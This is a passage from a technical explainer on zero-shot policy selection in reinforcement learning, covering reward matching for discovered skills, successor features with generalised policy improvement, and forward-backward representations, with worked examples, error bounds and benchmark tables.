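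IRM also worked with skills from DADS. On Fetch Reach, IRM with CEM scored 83.4, compared with 74.6 for ten random trials and 28.3 for a random skill. IRM with gradient descent scored 69.9, lower than the ten random trials.

### What breaks the matching

In several further tests, Adeniji and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The scores in these tests are on a smaller scale than those above.

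IRM scored 21.0 when it measured the distance between rewards with EPIC, 8.7 with L1 (the average absolute difference between the two rewards) and 7.9 with L2, which uses squared differences. The drop makes sense because a discriminator's score and a distance to a goal have no common unit. Learning a scale factor as well lowered the L1 and L2 scores to 5.5 and 4.0. Unlike EPIC, none of these alternatives ignores an added constant. The comparison also omits plain correlation, which ignores both scale and constants, so it does not show whether removing shaping helps.

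IRM scored 20.3 when states were sampled from across the workspace. The score fell to between 2.9 and 5.9 when the states for the correlation were sampled from 0 to 1 in every coordinate, regardless of the real bounds. It fell only to 16.3 when this narrow range was used just for the averages in the canonical form. A random skill scored 13.5 in the test of code lengths described below, so if the scales are the same, computing the correlation on badly chosen states is worse than choosing a skill at random.

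The user therefore has to know roughly which states are possible. That is easy for the position of a block on a table but much harder for camera images, since random pixels do not make a realistic scene. Adeniji and colleagues suggest training a generative model to produce realistic images.

Even with good bounds, many of the state pairs that IRM samples are impossible jumps, because it draws the two states separately. Wulfe and colleagues found the same problem with EPIC. IRM still got good results on the arm, but the problem could matter more where the discriminator generalises poorly. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) notes that the discriminators of several methods may not cope well with unseen goals or starting states.

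**Sparse rewards.** On a plane scaled to one unit on each side, Adeniji and colleagues gave a reward only within a certain radius of the goal. The EPIC distances were largely uninformative with a radius of 0.03, but with a radius of 0.07 they looked much like those for a reward based on distance to the goal. The number of rewarded samples could explain the difference. Of 1,024 points drawn at random from the plane, about three would fall within the smaller circle and about sixteen within the larger one. In a state space with more dimensions, a goal region of similar width would contain an even smaller share of the samples.

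**The length of the code.** The original argument for IRM was that trials become less effective as codes get longer. The results on Fetch Push do not support it:

| Numbers in the code | IRM, CEM | IRM, gradient descent | 10 random trials | CEM using trials | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.1 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 17.4 | 14.6 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 14.0 |
| 32 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 24.0 |
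| 64 | 21.9 | 1.7 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 18.2 |

IRM had a clear lead only with the shortest code. Ten random trials did at least as well with 64-number codes as with 8-number codes, presumably because many different codes produced useful pushes. Gradient descent failed with 64-number codes, and Adeniji and colleagues say this was probably because they had not tuned its step size. They also mention that discriminators tend to overfit when codes are long. This matters especially for CIC, because Laskin and colleagues got their best skills with 64 numbers and poor ones with fewer than ten.

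### Does a close reward mean a good skill?

The argument for IRM is that a skill is near-optimal for a task if it is near-optimal for its own intrinsic reward and that reward is close enough to the task's reward. EPIC's regret bound supports this when the bound's coverage condition holds. This leaves the question of how often trained skills meet both requirements.

Skill discovery maximises the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the code. At the maximum, every skill is exactly optimal for its own intrinsic reward, assuming a perfect discriminator and no other terms in the reward. This is because mutual information is a convex function of how often each skill visits each state. If a skill could earn more intrinsic reward by behaving differently, convexity implies that the change would also increase the mutual information, so training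 would not yet have reached the maximum.

In practice, training often adds other terms to the reward. By default, CIC rewards the agent for making varied transitions and uses the discriminator to organise them into skills, not as part of the reward. In Laskin and colleagues' tests on two simulated robots, this gave an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.62 when they added the discriminator's score to the reward. When they used the discriminator's score alone on a four-legged robot, the policy collapsed.

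Adeniji and colleagues set the weight of the variety bonus to zero for Fetch and 0.1 for the kitchen, so their policies trained mainly on the reward that IRM later matches. With CIC's default setting, the skills would be more varied, but we would have much less reason to expect each one to be optimal for its discriminator reward, which can weaken the case for matching them.

*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a poorly trained discriminator produces noisy rewards, which can make the policy's training unstable, and proposes a clipped linear reward to reduce the noise. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026), the robot trains with several discriminators, each for a different part of its observations, and with penalties for motor torque and unwanted movement. A single discriminator would therefore describe only part of what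 each skill learned to maximise.

The other requirement, that some skill's reward be close to the task's, is harder to meet. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied skill discovery that maximises mutual information exactly. They represent each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The possible policies then form a many-sided solid whose corners are optimal policies for different rewards. Maximising mutual information selects the corners farthest from the skills' average, so every skill is optimal for some reward.

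However, it does not select all the corners. Except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five states and three actions, there are at most 5 distinct skills but up to 243 corners. Making the code longer or continuous only produces duplicate skills. The best skill, whether chosen by trials or by matching rewards, will therefore be suboptimal for many tasks. The proof assumes that each skill can behave independently of the others, and it is unclear how closely this holds for real networks.

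Experiments on robot arms support the same conclusion. In three Fetch manipulation environments, *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) plotted how the object moved under 1,000 random skills from each of four methods. Only the paper's own method learned to move the object in all three environments. The others, including DADS and the 2018 method of Eysenbach and colleagues, mostly moved the arm, and a selection method can't choose a pushing skill that the library doesn't contain.

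Adeniji and colleagues avoided this difficulty on Fetch Push by replacing the arm's continuous actions with four actions that push the block forward, backward, left or right. They say this made skill learning more coherent. With these actions, nearly any skill moves the block, which may be why even a random skill scored 51.5. The result is good evidence that IRM can choose among pushing skills, but it does not show that the method works with the arm's original continuous actions.

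The tasks were also favourable because their rewards measure how far the arm, block or kitchen object is from a target, and skill discovery tends to produce skills that end up in different places. On a simulated plane, the skills with the smallest EPIC distances went to the goal and those with the largest went directly away from it. A task that depends on how the robot moves, such as walking smoothly or avoiding a wet floor, would be a harder test.

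IRM also returns a skill even when none is suitable. A large minimum distance could be used as a warning, but no single threshold is reliable. In the corridor, at a distance of 0.52, the chosen skill was perfect for one task and earned a tenth of the best return on another.

### Choosing several skills in a row

For longer tasks, Adeniji and colleagues divide the episode into equal parts, each with its own reward, and select one skill per part. This avoids training a second policy to switch between skills, but the user has to supply the subtasks and their order.

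IRM selects the first skill without environment interaction, but it needs interaction to select later ones. To select the second, it runs the first skill and computes the correlation on the later half of the recorded states. To select the third, it runs the first two. The recorded states show where the next skill will start, which random samples from the workspace do not.

Matching rewards takes few resources compared with running trials, as Adeniji and colleagues show in a later version of the work. In the table's Reach tasks, the arm reaches two targets in turn. In the other tasks, it pushes a block around a barrier or into a tunnel. The steps listed are those used to choose the skills.

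| Task | IRM, CEM | IRM, gradient descent | Trials | Steps, IRM | Steps, trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, easy | 89.5 | 86.7 | 80.7 | 25 | 225 |
| Reach, hard | 66.4 | 72.4 | 62.7 | 25 | 225 |
| Barrier, easy | 49.0 | 57.5 | 65.5 | 30 | 450 |
| Barrier, hard | 48.1 | 88.2 | 65.4 | 90 | 540 |
| Tunnel, easy | 40.8 | 49.1 | 52.2 | 30 | 450 |
| Tunnel, hard | 58.4 | 35.7 | 14.5 | 90 | 540 |

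The better IRM search beat trials on four of the six tasks, but which search was better depended on the task. Gradient descent scored 40 points more than CEM on the hard barrier task, and CEM scored 23 points more than gradient descent on the hard tunnel task. A user who wants to avoid trials cannot know in advance which search will do better. The trial-based method was fairly weak, since it tried only three to five skills for each part of the task.

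### Later work

Adeniji and colleagues presented IRM as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. Their later version makes more cautious claims and focuses more on using IRM to understand what skills do. It describes the link between EPIC distance and task reward as "some evidence" that matching can work. No independent group seems to have tested the method.

Skill discovery remains in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still explains it through the 2018 discriminator method and DADS, and *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports gains of up to 16% in zero-shot tests by changing which skills the agent practises during pretraining. But *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) select a skill by calculating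 its code with linear regression on rewards. This is faster than searching, but it assumes the reward is approximately a weighted sum of learned features, an assumption IRM does not require.

*Lever* (2026) is closer to IRM because it keeps a library of policies with the reward functions they were trained on. It also stores trajectories and estimates of each policy's returns, which it uses to select or combine policies without running them. With this information, a selection method can consider the states a policy visits as well as its reward function.

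## Choosing from a library of stored policies: successor features

The visit records used to score the corridor robot's skills need one entry per cell, but a robot arm with continuous joint angles has no cells to count. Successor features apply the same arithmetic to a short list of features instead of cells. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proposed them for reusing old policies when the reward changes but the environment does not.

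### One total per feature

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a red crate, a blue crate or both. The first feature is 1 at every step on which the robot carries the red crate and 0 otherwise. The second does the same for the blue crate. A task gives each feature a weight, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum

r = φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ = φ · z

where φ is the list of features and z is the task vector. The successor features of a policy, written ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy will collect:

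ψ = E[φ(now) + γφ(one step later) + γ²φ(two steps later) + ...]

If γ is 0.9, a robot that carries a crate at every step gets a discounted total of 10 for that crate. Policy A never puts the red crate down and sometimes picks up the blue one, so its totals for red and blue are (10, 1). Policy B mostly carries the blue crate, and its totals are (2, 8).

The weights are the same at every step, so we can add up the features first and then apply the weights once. A policy's return on any task is therefore the dot product ψ · z.

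| Task vector | Return of A | Return of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 + 16 = 18 | B |
| (1, −1) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 − 8 = −6 | A |

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) calls a single list like (10, 1) the policy's feature occupancy, which is an average over starting states. Successor features give a separate list for each pair of state and first action, assuming that the agent takes that action and then follows the policy.

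An agent can learn these lists before it has a task. Each total follows the same recursion as an ordinary return (the feature now, plus γ times the total from the next state on), so any standard method for estimating returns works with the feature in place of the reward. With one feature per cell, the lists are the corridor robot's visit records.

### A reward outside the span

Now suppose the robot earns 3 on every step when it carries both crates, and nothing otherwise. No choice of weights produces this reward, because any weights that give 0 for carrying either crate alone also give 0 for carrying both.

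Policy A always has the red crate, so it carries both whenever it has the blue one, and it returns 3 × 1 = 3. Policy B's return depends on when it carries the red crate. It returns 3 × 2 = 6 if it does so only while holding the blue one, and 0 if it does so only after putting the blue one down. B's totals are (2, 8) in both cases, so they don't determine whether B is better or worse than A.

Adding a third feature for "both crates" would bring this reward into the span, but the agent would then have to learn a third total for every stored policy. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) suggests using the rewards of some training tasks as the features. Each policy's successor features are then its returns on those tasks. The designer no longer has to invent abstract features, but must pick training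 tasks whose rewards can be combined to approximate those of later tasks.

### Finding the task vector by least squares

When the reward arrives as labelled states, the agent finds the task vector by linear regression. It chooses the z that minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s) · z)² over the labelled states, which has the closed-form solution

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

If the reward is given as a formula, the agent can use it to label stored states. For a reward inside the span, a few labels can be enough. For example, a label of 1 for a state with only the red crate and a label of 3 for a state with both crates give z = (1, 2) exactly. But if every labelled state has both crates or neither, all weights that add up to 3 fit the labels equally well, and some favour A while others favour B.

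When a reward lies outside the span of the features, the chosen policy also depends on how often each situation occurs in the data. For example, suppose the reward is the bonus for carrying both crates, and the labelled states are split equally among no crate, red only, blue only and both. The best fit is z = (1, 1), which scores A at 11 and B at 10. Doubling the number of red-only states changes the fit to (0.6, 1.2) and the scores to 7.2 and 10.8, so the choice switches to B although the reward is the same. The fit is even more fragile when the reward appears in only a few stored states.

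The user can at least check the regression's errors for this problem before the robot moves. With equal numbers, the fitted reward is off by 1 in three of the four situations.

### Choosing again in every state

So far the agent has picked one policy and kept it. With generalised policy improvement (GPI), which Barreto and colleagues introduced together with successor features, the agent compares all the stored policies again in every state. For each stored policy and each possible action, it computes the return from taking that action and then following that policy. It then takes the action with the highest return.

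This can produce behaviour that no stored policy contains. In the corridor task that gives a reward of 1 only in cell 4, neither stored skill stops there. Under GPI, the robot first moves right into cell 4. There it compares its options:

| Action in cell 4 | Best stored skill to follow afterwards | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Either | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Move right | Left-going | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 |
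| Move left | Right-going | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 |

Staying has the highest estimate, so the robot stays. At the next step it is in the same cell with the same estimates, so it stays again, and it gets a return of 9, the best possible from its starting cell. The estimate of 1.9 was far too low because it assumed that the robot would leave after one more step, but it still led to the right action.

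Barreto and colleagues prove that with exact estimates, GPI does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. The options include each stored policy's own next action, so taking the best option and then following the matching policy is at least as good as following any stored policy from the start. In the next state, the agent either keeps to that plan or switches to one with an equal or higher return, and the same is true at every later step.

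If the estimates can be wrong by up to ε, GPI may fall short of the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9. Overestimates are especially harmful because GPI takes a maximum, so one inflated estimate can decide the action. Barreto and colleagues limited this problem in their experiments by continuing to update whichever stored policy had determined the action. An agent that must choose without interaction cannot correct its estimates this way.

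The guarantee of doing as well as the stored policies is also weak when all of them are poor. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who arrives in a city knowing the best café and the best restaurant. She can look around for places that serve both coffee and food, at a small penalty in reward. One stored policy always goes to the café and the other to the restaurant, even after looking around. Exploring therefore never appears worth the penalty, so GPI never explores. If she wants coffee and food equally, she gets a reward of about 0.71, whereas a place serving both would have given her nearly 1 if the penalty for finding it was small.

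### The original transfer experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated space of four rooms, where the agent had to reach a goal while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rooms held 12 objects of three kinds. Every 20,000 steps the value of each kind changed at random, which created a new task, and the agent faced 250 tasks in all. They compared the method with two others. One was Q-learning, a standard algorithm, which started again on each task. The other was a version of Q-learning that followed old policies part of the time, favouring those that had earned the most.

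Successor features with GPI earned more than twice the average return of policy reuse, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. Without GPI, the agent still started ahead of policy reuse but ended up improving no faster. This suggests that most of the lasting gain came from combining the stored policies. The agent also did well with features it had learned from the first 20 tasks. Adding 15 worthless objects of six new kinds, or random noise in the features, lowered returns gradually but did not make them collapse.

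These results show that old policies help on new tasks, but the agent still relied on interaction with the environment. It estimated each task vector from the rewards it received while acting, and it kept training throughout the task. It had a good approximation of the reward after only 200 steps in a new task.

The second experiment is closer to choosing a policy from the reward function alone. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 target positions. The agent trained on four of them, for 200,000 steps each, and never on the other eight. The researchers supplied the task vector, so the agent did not have to infer the task. Its returns on the eight test targets rose as it trained on the other four, and it quickly reached near-optimal performance on each training target. However, the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets. Every test reward was therefore in the span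 of the features by design, and the researchers had to know the test targets before training began.

### One network in place of the library

A library needs a separate set of successor features for every policy, and it may contain no policy that suits a new task. Borsa and colleagues replace the library with universal successor features, a single network ψ(s, a, z) that also takes a task vector z. Each z stands for the best policy for the task it describes. For a new task, the agent computes z and takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. This policy is optimal if the network is exact and the reward is in the span of the features.

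The agent records the features at every step, so it can compute what the reward would have been under any task vector. It can therefore train the network on policies it has never carried out. In the traveller example, Borsa and colleagues collected experience using only the coffee task and the food task, but trained the network on policies for random mixtures of the two. The agent soon made nearly optimal choices across the whole range of preferences.

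The agent can also use the same network for GPI. In each state, it can compare the network's policies for the training tasks, use the policy for the new task, or compare them all. Borsa and colleagues tested all three options in a three-dimensional room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw in first person. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object. The test tasks combined object types, and some included negative rewards, which the agent had not seen in training.

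All three versions handled the new tasks well without further learning, and they beat networks that predicted returns directly, without successor features. GPI over the four training policies did better than using the new task's policy alone. Adding the new task's policy to those four sometimes made results worse, especially when some objects had negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think errors in the network's output for the unfamiliar task vector probably caused this. When they trained on a wider spread of task vectors, using the new task's policy alone did nearly as well as GPI.

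The choice of training task vectors also matters in later systems. Bendib and colleagues show that with many features, a random task vector tends to give nearly the same return to every policy, so the network has little to learn from. Taking the vectors from stretches of recorded behaviour instead raised zero-shot scores by 20% on average.

The features are a larger problem. Touati and colleagues trained universal successor features with ten ways of producing features automatically and tested them on 13 simulated control tasks. Features from the Laplacian, a mathematical description of which states lead to which, did well. Most others, including those from autoencoders and contrastive learning, did well in some settings and badly in others. This inconsistency is one reason to learn the features and policies together, as forward-backward representations do.

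### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues bound the regret of successor features with GPI by adding three terms:

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × min ‖z − zᵢ‖ + 2/(1 − γ) × max |r − φ · z| + ‖z‖ × max ‖ψᵢ − ψ̃ᵢ‖

Here z is the fitted task vector, zᵢ is the vector for which stored policy i is optimal, φ_max is the largest norm of the feature vector, and ψ̃ᵢ is the learned estimate of ψᵢ. The bound holds even for the worst starting state.

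The first term scales with the distance to the nearest trained task. Suppose policy A is the best one for task (1, 0) and B is the best for (0, 1), and the new task is (1, 2). B is also the best policy for (0, 2), since doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, and (0, 2) is at a distance of 1 from the new task. With γ at 0.9 and φ_max at 1.41, the term is about 28. No policy can lose more than 30 on this task, so the bound is almost uninformative. Distance is more useful for deciding which policies to store. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a policy only when its task is farther than some threshold from all the stored ones, which spreads a limited library over the tasks that matter.

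The second term accounts for the part of the reward outside the span. For the two-crate bonus with equal numbers of labelled states, the largest misfit is 1 and the term is 20, again out of a possible 30. The term uses the largest error, whereas least squares minimises the average squared error, so a fit with a small average error can still miss a rare state where the reward is large. Barreto and colleagues included a similar term in their 2018 bound and expected performance to decline gradually as rewards move away from the span.

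The last term is the error in the learned successor features, and Di Ventura and colleagues' version of it appears to be too small. They take it from Borsa and colleagues, who cite the original theorem of Barreto and colleagues as proof. But that theorem multiplies this error by 2/(1 − γ) too, as does the restatement in *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026). On task (1, 2), an error of 0.1 in the learned totals adds 0.2 to the bound without the factor and 4.5 with it. The larger figure is safer to use because a wrong estimate can mislead the agent at every step.

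A user can calculate the first term before the robot acts and check the misfit on whatever states the data contain. The error in the successor features is harder to check because the true totals are unknown. This matters for universal successor features, whose bound has no distance term. The user can always query the network for the new task's own policy, but the output may be poor if the network trained on nothing similar. In that case, the distance still affects the result, through an error the user cannot measure.

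Di Ventura and colleagues observed this trade-off in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, small enough that they could compute every term exactly. Their features marked which block of cells the agent was in. Smaller blocks could express more rewards, and the misfit eventually fell to zero. But with a fixed number of stored policies, the distance error grew as the task vectors got longer. Universal successor features avoided the distance error but had a much larger error in the learned features. The methods had similar total errors.

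All of this assumes that the environment behaves as it did in training. Nikulski and colleagues extend the bound to changed dynamics, such as a floor that has become more slippery. One added term depends on the mismatch in dynamics with the nearest stored task, and another on the largest mismatch in the library, because any stored policy can determine the next action under GPI. They also built a version of successor features that takes the new dynamics as an input. In a 12-cell grid where moves could slip sideways, it chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features trained on the same four environments.

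In the same test, a variant trained with only one step reward made the largest errors in estimated return, twice those of universal successor features, but it still chose the best action in 91.3% of states. An error in the estimates causes a loss only if it changes which action has the highest estimate, so the actual loss can be much smaller than the bound.

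## One model for every reward: forward-backward representations

Successor features handle only rewards that are weighted sums of features fixed in advance. A forward-backward (FB) representation learns its features and policies together, from recorded transitions that carry no rewards. Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed the method in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* and proved that perfect training would give an optimal policy for every reward. Later work has mostly examined how far practical training falls short of that.

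### Predicting visits with two networks

The corridor robot's visit records list the discounted time it spends in each cell. The successor measure extends such records to environments without cells. For a given policy, starting state s₀ and first action a₀, it assigns a number to any set X of states:

M(s₀, a₀, X) = P(in X now) + γ P(in X one step later) + γ² P(in X two steps later) + ...

In the corridor, X can be a single cell. For a robot arm, it can be every position with the elbow at 30 to 40 degrees. The measure totals 1/(1 − γ) over all states, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Touati and Ollivier define the measure over state-action pairs, so that rewards can depend on the action too.

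Multiplying the measure by the reward and adding up the results gives the policy's return, just as with visit records. But a full table would need an entry for every combination of start, destination and policy. FB replaces the table with two neural networks that each output d numbers. The forward network F(s₀, a₀, z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action a₀ in s₀ and then follows the policy for task vector z. The backward network B(s) describes the ways to reach s. Training aims for

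F(s₀, a₀, z) · B(s) = M(s₀, a₀, s) / ρ(s)

where ρ(s) is the share of state s in the data.

### From a reward to a policy

When a new reward r arrives, the agent computes its task vector as an average over the stored states:

z = E[B(s) r(s)]

In every state s, it then takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

Suppose the five corridor cells are equally common in the data, so ρ is 0.2 for each. Let B have five numbers, with a 1 in the position of the current cell and 0 elsewhere. If the robot goes right from cell 3 and stays at the door, its discounted visits to the five cells are 0, 0, 1, 0.9 and 8.1, and dividing by 0.2 gives F = (0, 0, 5, 4.5, 40.5). The door task has z = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2). The dot product of F and z is 8.1, the same return as before.

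The rule works because F · z is the average of F · B(s) r(s) over the data, which equals the sum of visits times rewards. F · z is therefore the return of the policy for z on reward r. That policy always takes the action with the highest F · z, and a policy that always takes the best action according to its own returns is optimal.

Touati and Ollivier prove that the chosen policy is optimal, and that F · z is the optimal return, under four conditions. The dot product must match the ratio exactly for every task vector and every starting state and action. Each policy must take the action with the highest F · z, and the reward must be bounded. The agent must average over the same distribution of states that it used in training.

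The condition on the distribution matters when someone labels a separate set of states. In the wet-floor task, with a penalty of 2 in cell 4, the correct task vector is (0, 0, 0, −0.4, 0.2), which gives going right a score of 6.3. If 60% of the labelled states are cell 4 and each other cell makes up 10%, the vector becomes (0, 0, 0, −1.2, 0.1). The score for going right then falls to −1.35, and the robot avoids the door. Least squares on the same five features would correct for how often each cell appears.

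For simple tasks, the agent can set z without computing an average. To reach a known state, it can set z to that state's B value. To avoid other states on the way, it subtracts their B values from z, multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the penalty.

Real networks only approximate the ratio. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the average error is at most ε from every starting point, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 30ε, while no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is therefore uninformative once ε reaches 1/3, which is just over 3% of the ratio's average value of 10 over the data.

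### Training without rewards

The successor measure, like successor features, follows the same recursion as a return. Each training step draws a recorded transition, a random task vector and an unrelated recorded state. It then adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to that state fit the recursion. Every transition leads to some state, so the networks learn from all of the data, even when rewards are rare.

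FB needs no separate rule for learning features. Touati and colleagues show that F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B. Successor features alone can satisfy their recursion with every feature set to zero, but F and B cannot be zero because the visits they predict must have a positive total.

Training is difficult because it is circular. F has to predict which states each policy will visit, but the policies use F to choose their actions. Whenever F changes, the policies change, and so do the visits F should predict.

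### A representation that is too small

Suppose the data contain four equally common states and the representation has one dimension, with B equal to 1, 1, −1 and −1. A new task gives rewards of 1, −1, 1 and −1 in those states. The task vector is

z = (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0

so F · z is 0 for every action. The agent has no basis for choosing, even if it could easily go to the first state and stay there. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge this limit: a reward that is uncorrelated with B has the same effect as no reward.

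In practice the agent averages over a sample, so the result is rarely exactly zero, and sampling noise determines which of two opposite behaviours the agent adopts. For example, if 100 labelled states include 30 of the first, 20 of the second and 25 of each of the others, z is 0.1 and the agent favours the first two states. If the first two counts are swapped, z is −0.1 and the agent favours the other two.

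Other tasks lose only part of their information. Rewards of 2, 0, 0 and −2 give z = 1, the same as rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The agent therefore treats the first two states as equally good and may settle in the second, where the reward is 0. As with least squares, a user can catch this before the agent moves by comparing the real reward with the one that z represents, B(s) × z. They differ by 1 in every state, both in this example and in the previous one.

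A second dimension with values 1, −1, 1 and −1 would fix both tasks. Training shapes B to predict long-run movement, so B is most likely to lose fine detail. Touati and Ollivier observed that long-range behaviour is preserved while rewards blur locally, so a robot might go to the right end of the corridor but confuse cells 4 and 5.

Training B only on the part of the state that rewards will depend on can save dimensions. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the player's position while F still received the full state, so the theorem covers every reward that depends only on position. They also tested FB on mazes and a simulated reaching arm and found that about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation.

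Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features in 2022 and found that FB gave the best and most consistent results. With data from a good exploration method, FB reached 85% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately on each task using the same data and the task's rewards. FB became a common starting point for general pretrained agents, including humanoid controllers.

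### How many dimensions an exact answer needs

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. They treat the successor measure as a table with one row for each starting pair and one column for each destination pair. This table is invertible for any policy, so its rank equals the number of pairs. The product of F and B has rank at most d, the representation's dimension, so d must be at least the number of pairs.

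The corridor has five cells and three actions, so it needs 15 dimensions, or 5 if rewards depend only on the cell. An arm with continuous joint angles needs infinitely many. Larger networks do not remove this limit, because it comes from the length of the lists they output.

Touati and Ollivier had already proved that slightly more dimensions than this limit are enough in finite environments, and Touati and colleagues had noted that continuous environments need infinitely many. Zheng and colleagues add the proof that no smaller representation can be exact.

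They also prove that with fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal return can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. The proof takes a reward with a task vector of zero, as in the four-state example, and multiplies it by a large number, so the true return grows while the prediction stays at zero. The size of this error is less serious than the number of such rewards, because the amount at stake and Touati and Ollivier's bound grow by the same factor as the error. With N state-action pairs, at least N − d independent rewards have a task vector of zero.

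Zheng and colleagues describe the convergence of FB training as an open question. They show that the usual convergence proof in reinforcement learning does not apply to FB. That proof shows that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together by a factor of γ. In FB, rotating F and B together leaves every dot product between them unchanged but changes F · z, and therefore the policies. Two representations can thus make identical predictions and still receive different updates. FB may still converge, but proving it would require a different argument.

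They also trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions, using the nine dimensions that an exact answer needs. After 100,000 steps, the squared error in the predicted ratio was still about 0.04. The error persisted with other learning rates, network designs and training losses, and in a second environment with five states. These results show that FB can miss the exact solution even when one exists. They are weaker evidence that FB's policies behave badly, because the remaining errors were fairly small and the training used softened policies that do not always take the best action.

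These results are consistent with the 2021 theorem, which assumes that the representation is exact. Zheng and colleagues also prove that an exact representation gives the optimal policy for every reward. But their results rule out the stronger reading of the original title, because in a continuous environment no representation of finite size can be exact for all rewards. No one has yet proved that training finds the best representation of a given size.

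### Learning from one fixed policy

Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler variant, one-step FB, that removes the circularity. The forward network no longer takes a task vector and predicts only the visits of the policy that collected the data. That policy never changes, so the networks have a fixed target. For a new reward, the agent computes z as before and favours the action with the highest F(s, a) · z. This is the best action if the agent then returns to the policy that collected the data.

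In the three-state environment, all of one-step FB's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. The comparison favors one-step FB, because predicting one fixed policy is much easier than predicting the best policy for every task.

One-step estimates don't guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose the corridor data come from a robot that moves left, moves right or stays at random, and the new task is the wet-floor task with a penalty of 2. A robot that enters cell 4 and then moves at random will keep returning to the wet floor, so from cell 3 the exact one-step estimates are −3.8 for going right, −2.2 for staying and −1.4 for going left. The robot therefore goes to the charger and earns 0, although crossing the wet floor once and staying at the door would earn 6.3. With an exact FB representation, the robot would cross.

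Zheng and colleagues report that one-step FB improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average. They tested it in ten simulated domains, with 50 or 128 dimensions. The first four rows below show returns, with a maximum of 1,000, or 250 for the Jaco arm. The other rows show success rates in percent. The last column shows the best score among five other methods.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
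|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Arranging a scene | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Arranging a scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

The ratios in this table average about 1.4, a figure Zheng and colleagues also quote. Much of this gain comes from the four-legged robot and the Jaco arm. Without those two, the average gain is 18%, part of which comes from the cube success rate rising from 2% to 3%. One-step FB did worse than FB in two domains. It is a strong method for locomotion, but the cube and scene results show that neither version reliably handles manipulation with sparse rewards.

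Zheng and colleagues tried up to 512 dimensions in one-step FB, but adding dimensions did not consistently improve it. If the main problem on these benchmarks were that short task vectors lose information about the reward, longer vectors should have helped more. Both versions departed from the theorem's rule for z by giving extra weight to states with high rewards.

### Separating the errors in Four Rooms

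Di Ventura and colleagues also tested FB in their four-room grid. They calculated B directly from the successor measures of the training policies so that unstable training would not affect the comparison. Each task rewarded the cells around a goal, with less reward farther away. The table compares FB's sources of error with those of both kinds of successor features.

| Method | Reward outside the span | Missing policies or dimensions | Error in learned predictions |
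|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | Falls to zero with more features | Grows with more features | Smallest |
| Universal successor features | Falls to zero with more features | None | Larger, grows with dimensions |
| FB | None | Largest source, falls with dimensions | Larger, grows with dimensions |

FB's main error came from having too few dimensions to reproduce the successor measure. Adding dimensions reduced this error but made F harder to learn, since F then had to generalise over longer task vectors. FB's total error was similar to that of the other two methods.

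FB has no separate reward error partly because the bound counts the loss from a reward outside the span of B as an error in the factorisation. The loss on the four-state task would therefore appear in the table's third column, although it has the same cause as the loss on the two-crate bonus that successor features could not express.

Like universal successor features, FB had larger errors in its learned predictions when the new task was far from all the training tasks, and its bound has no separate term that the user could check to detect this.

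### When the data leave out actions

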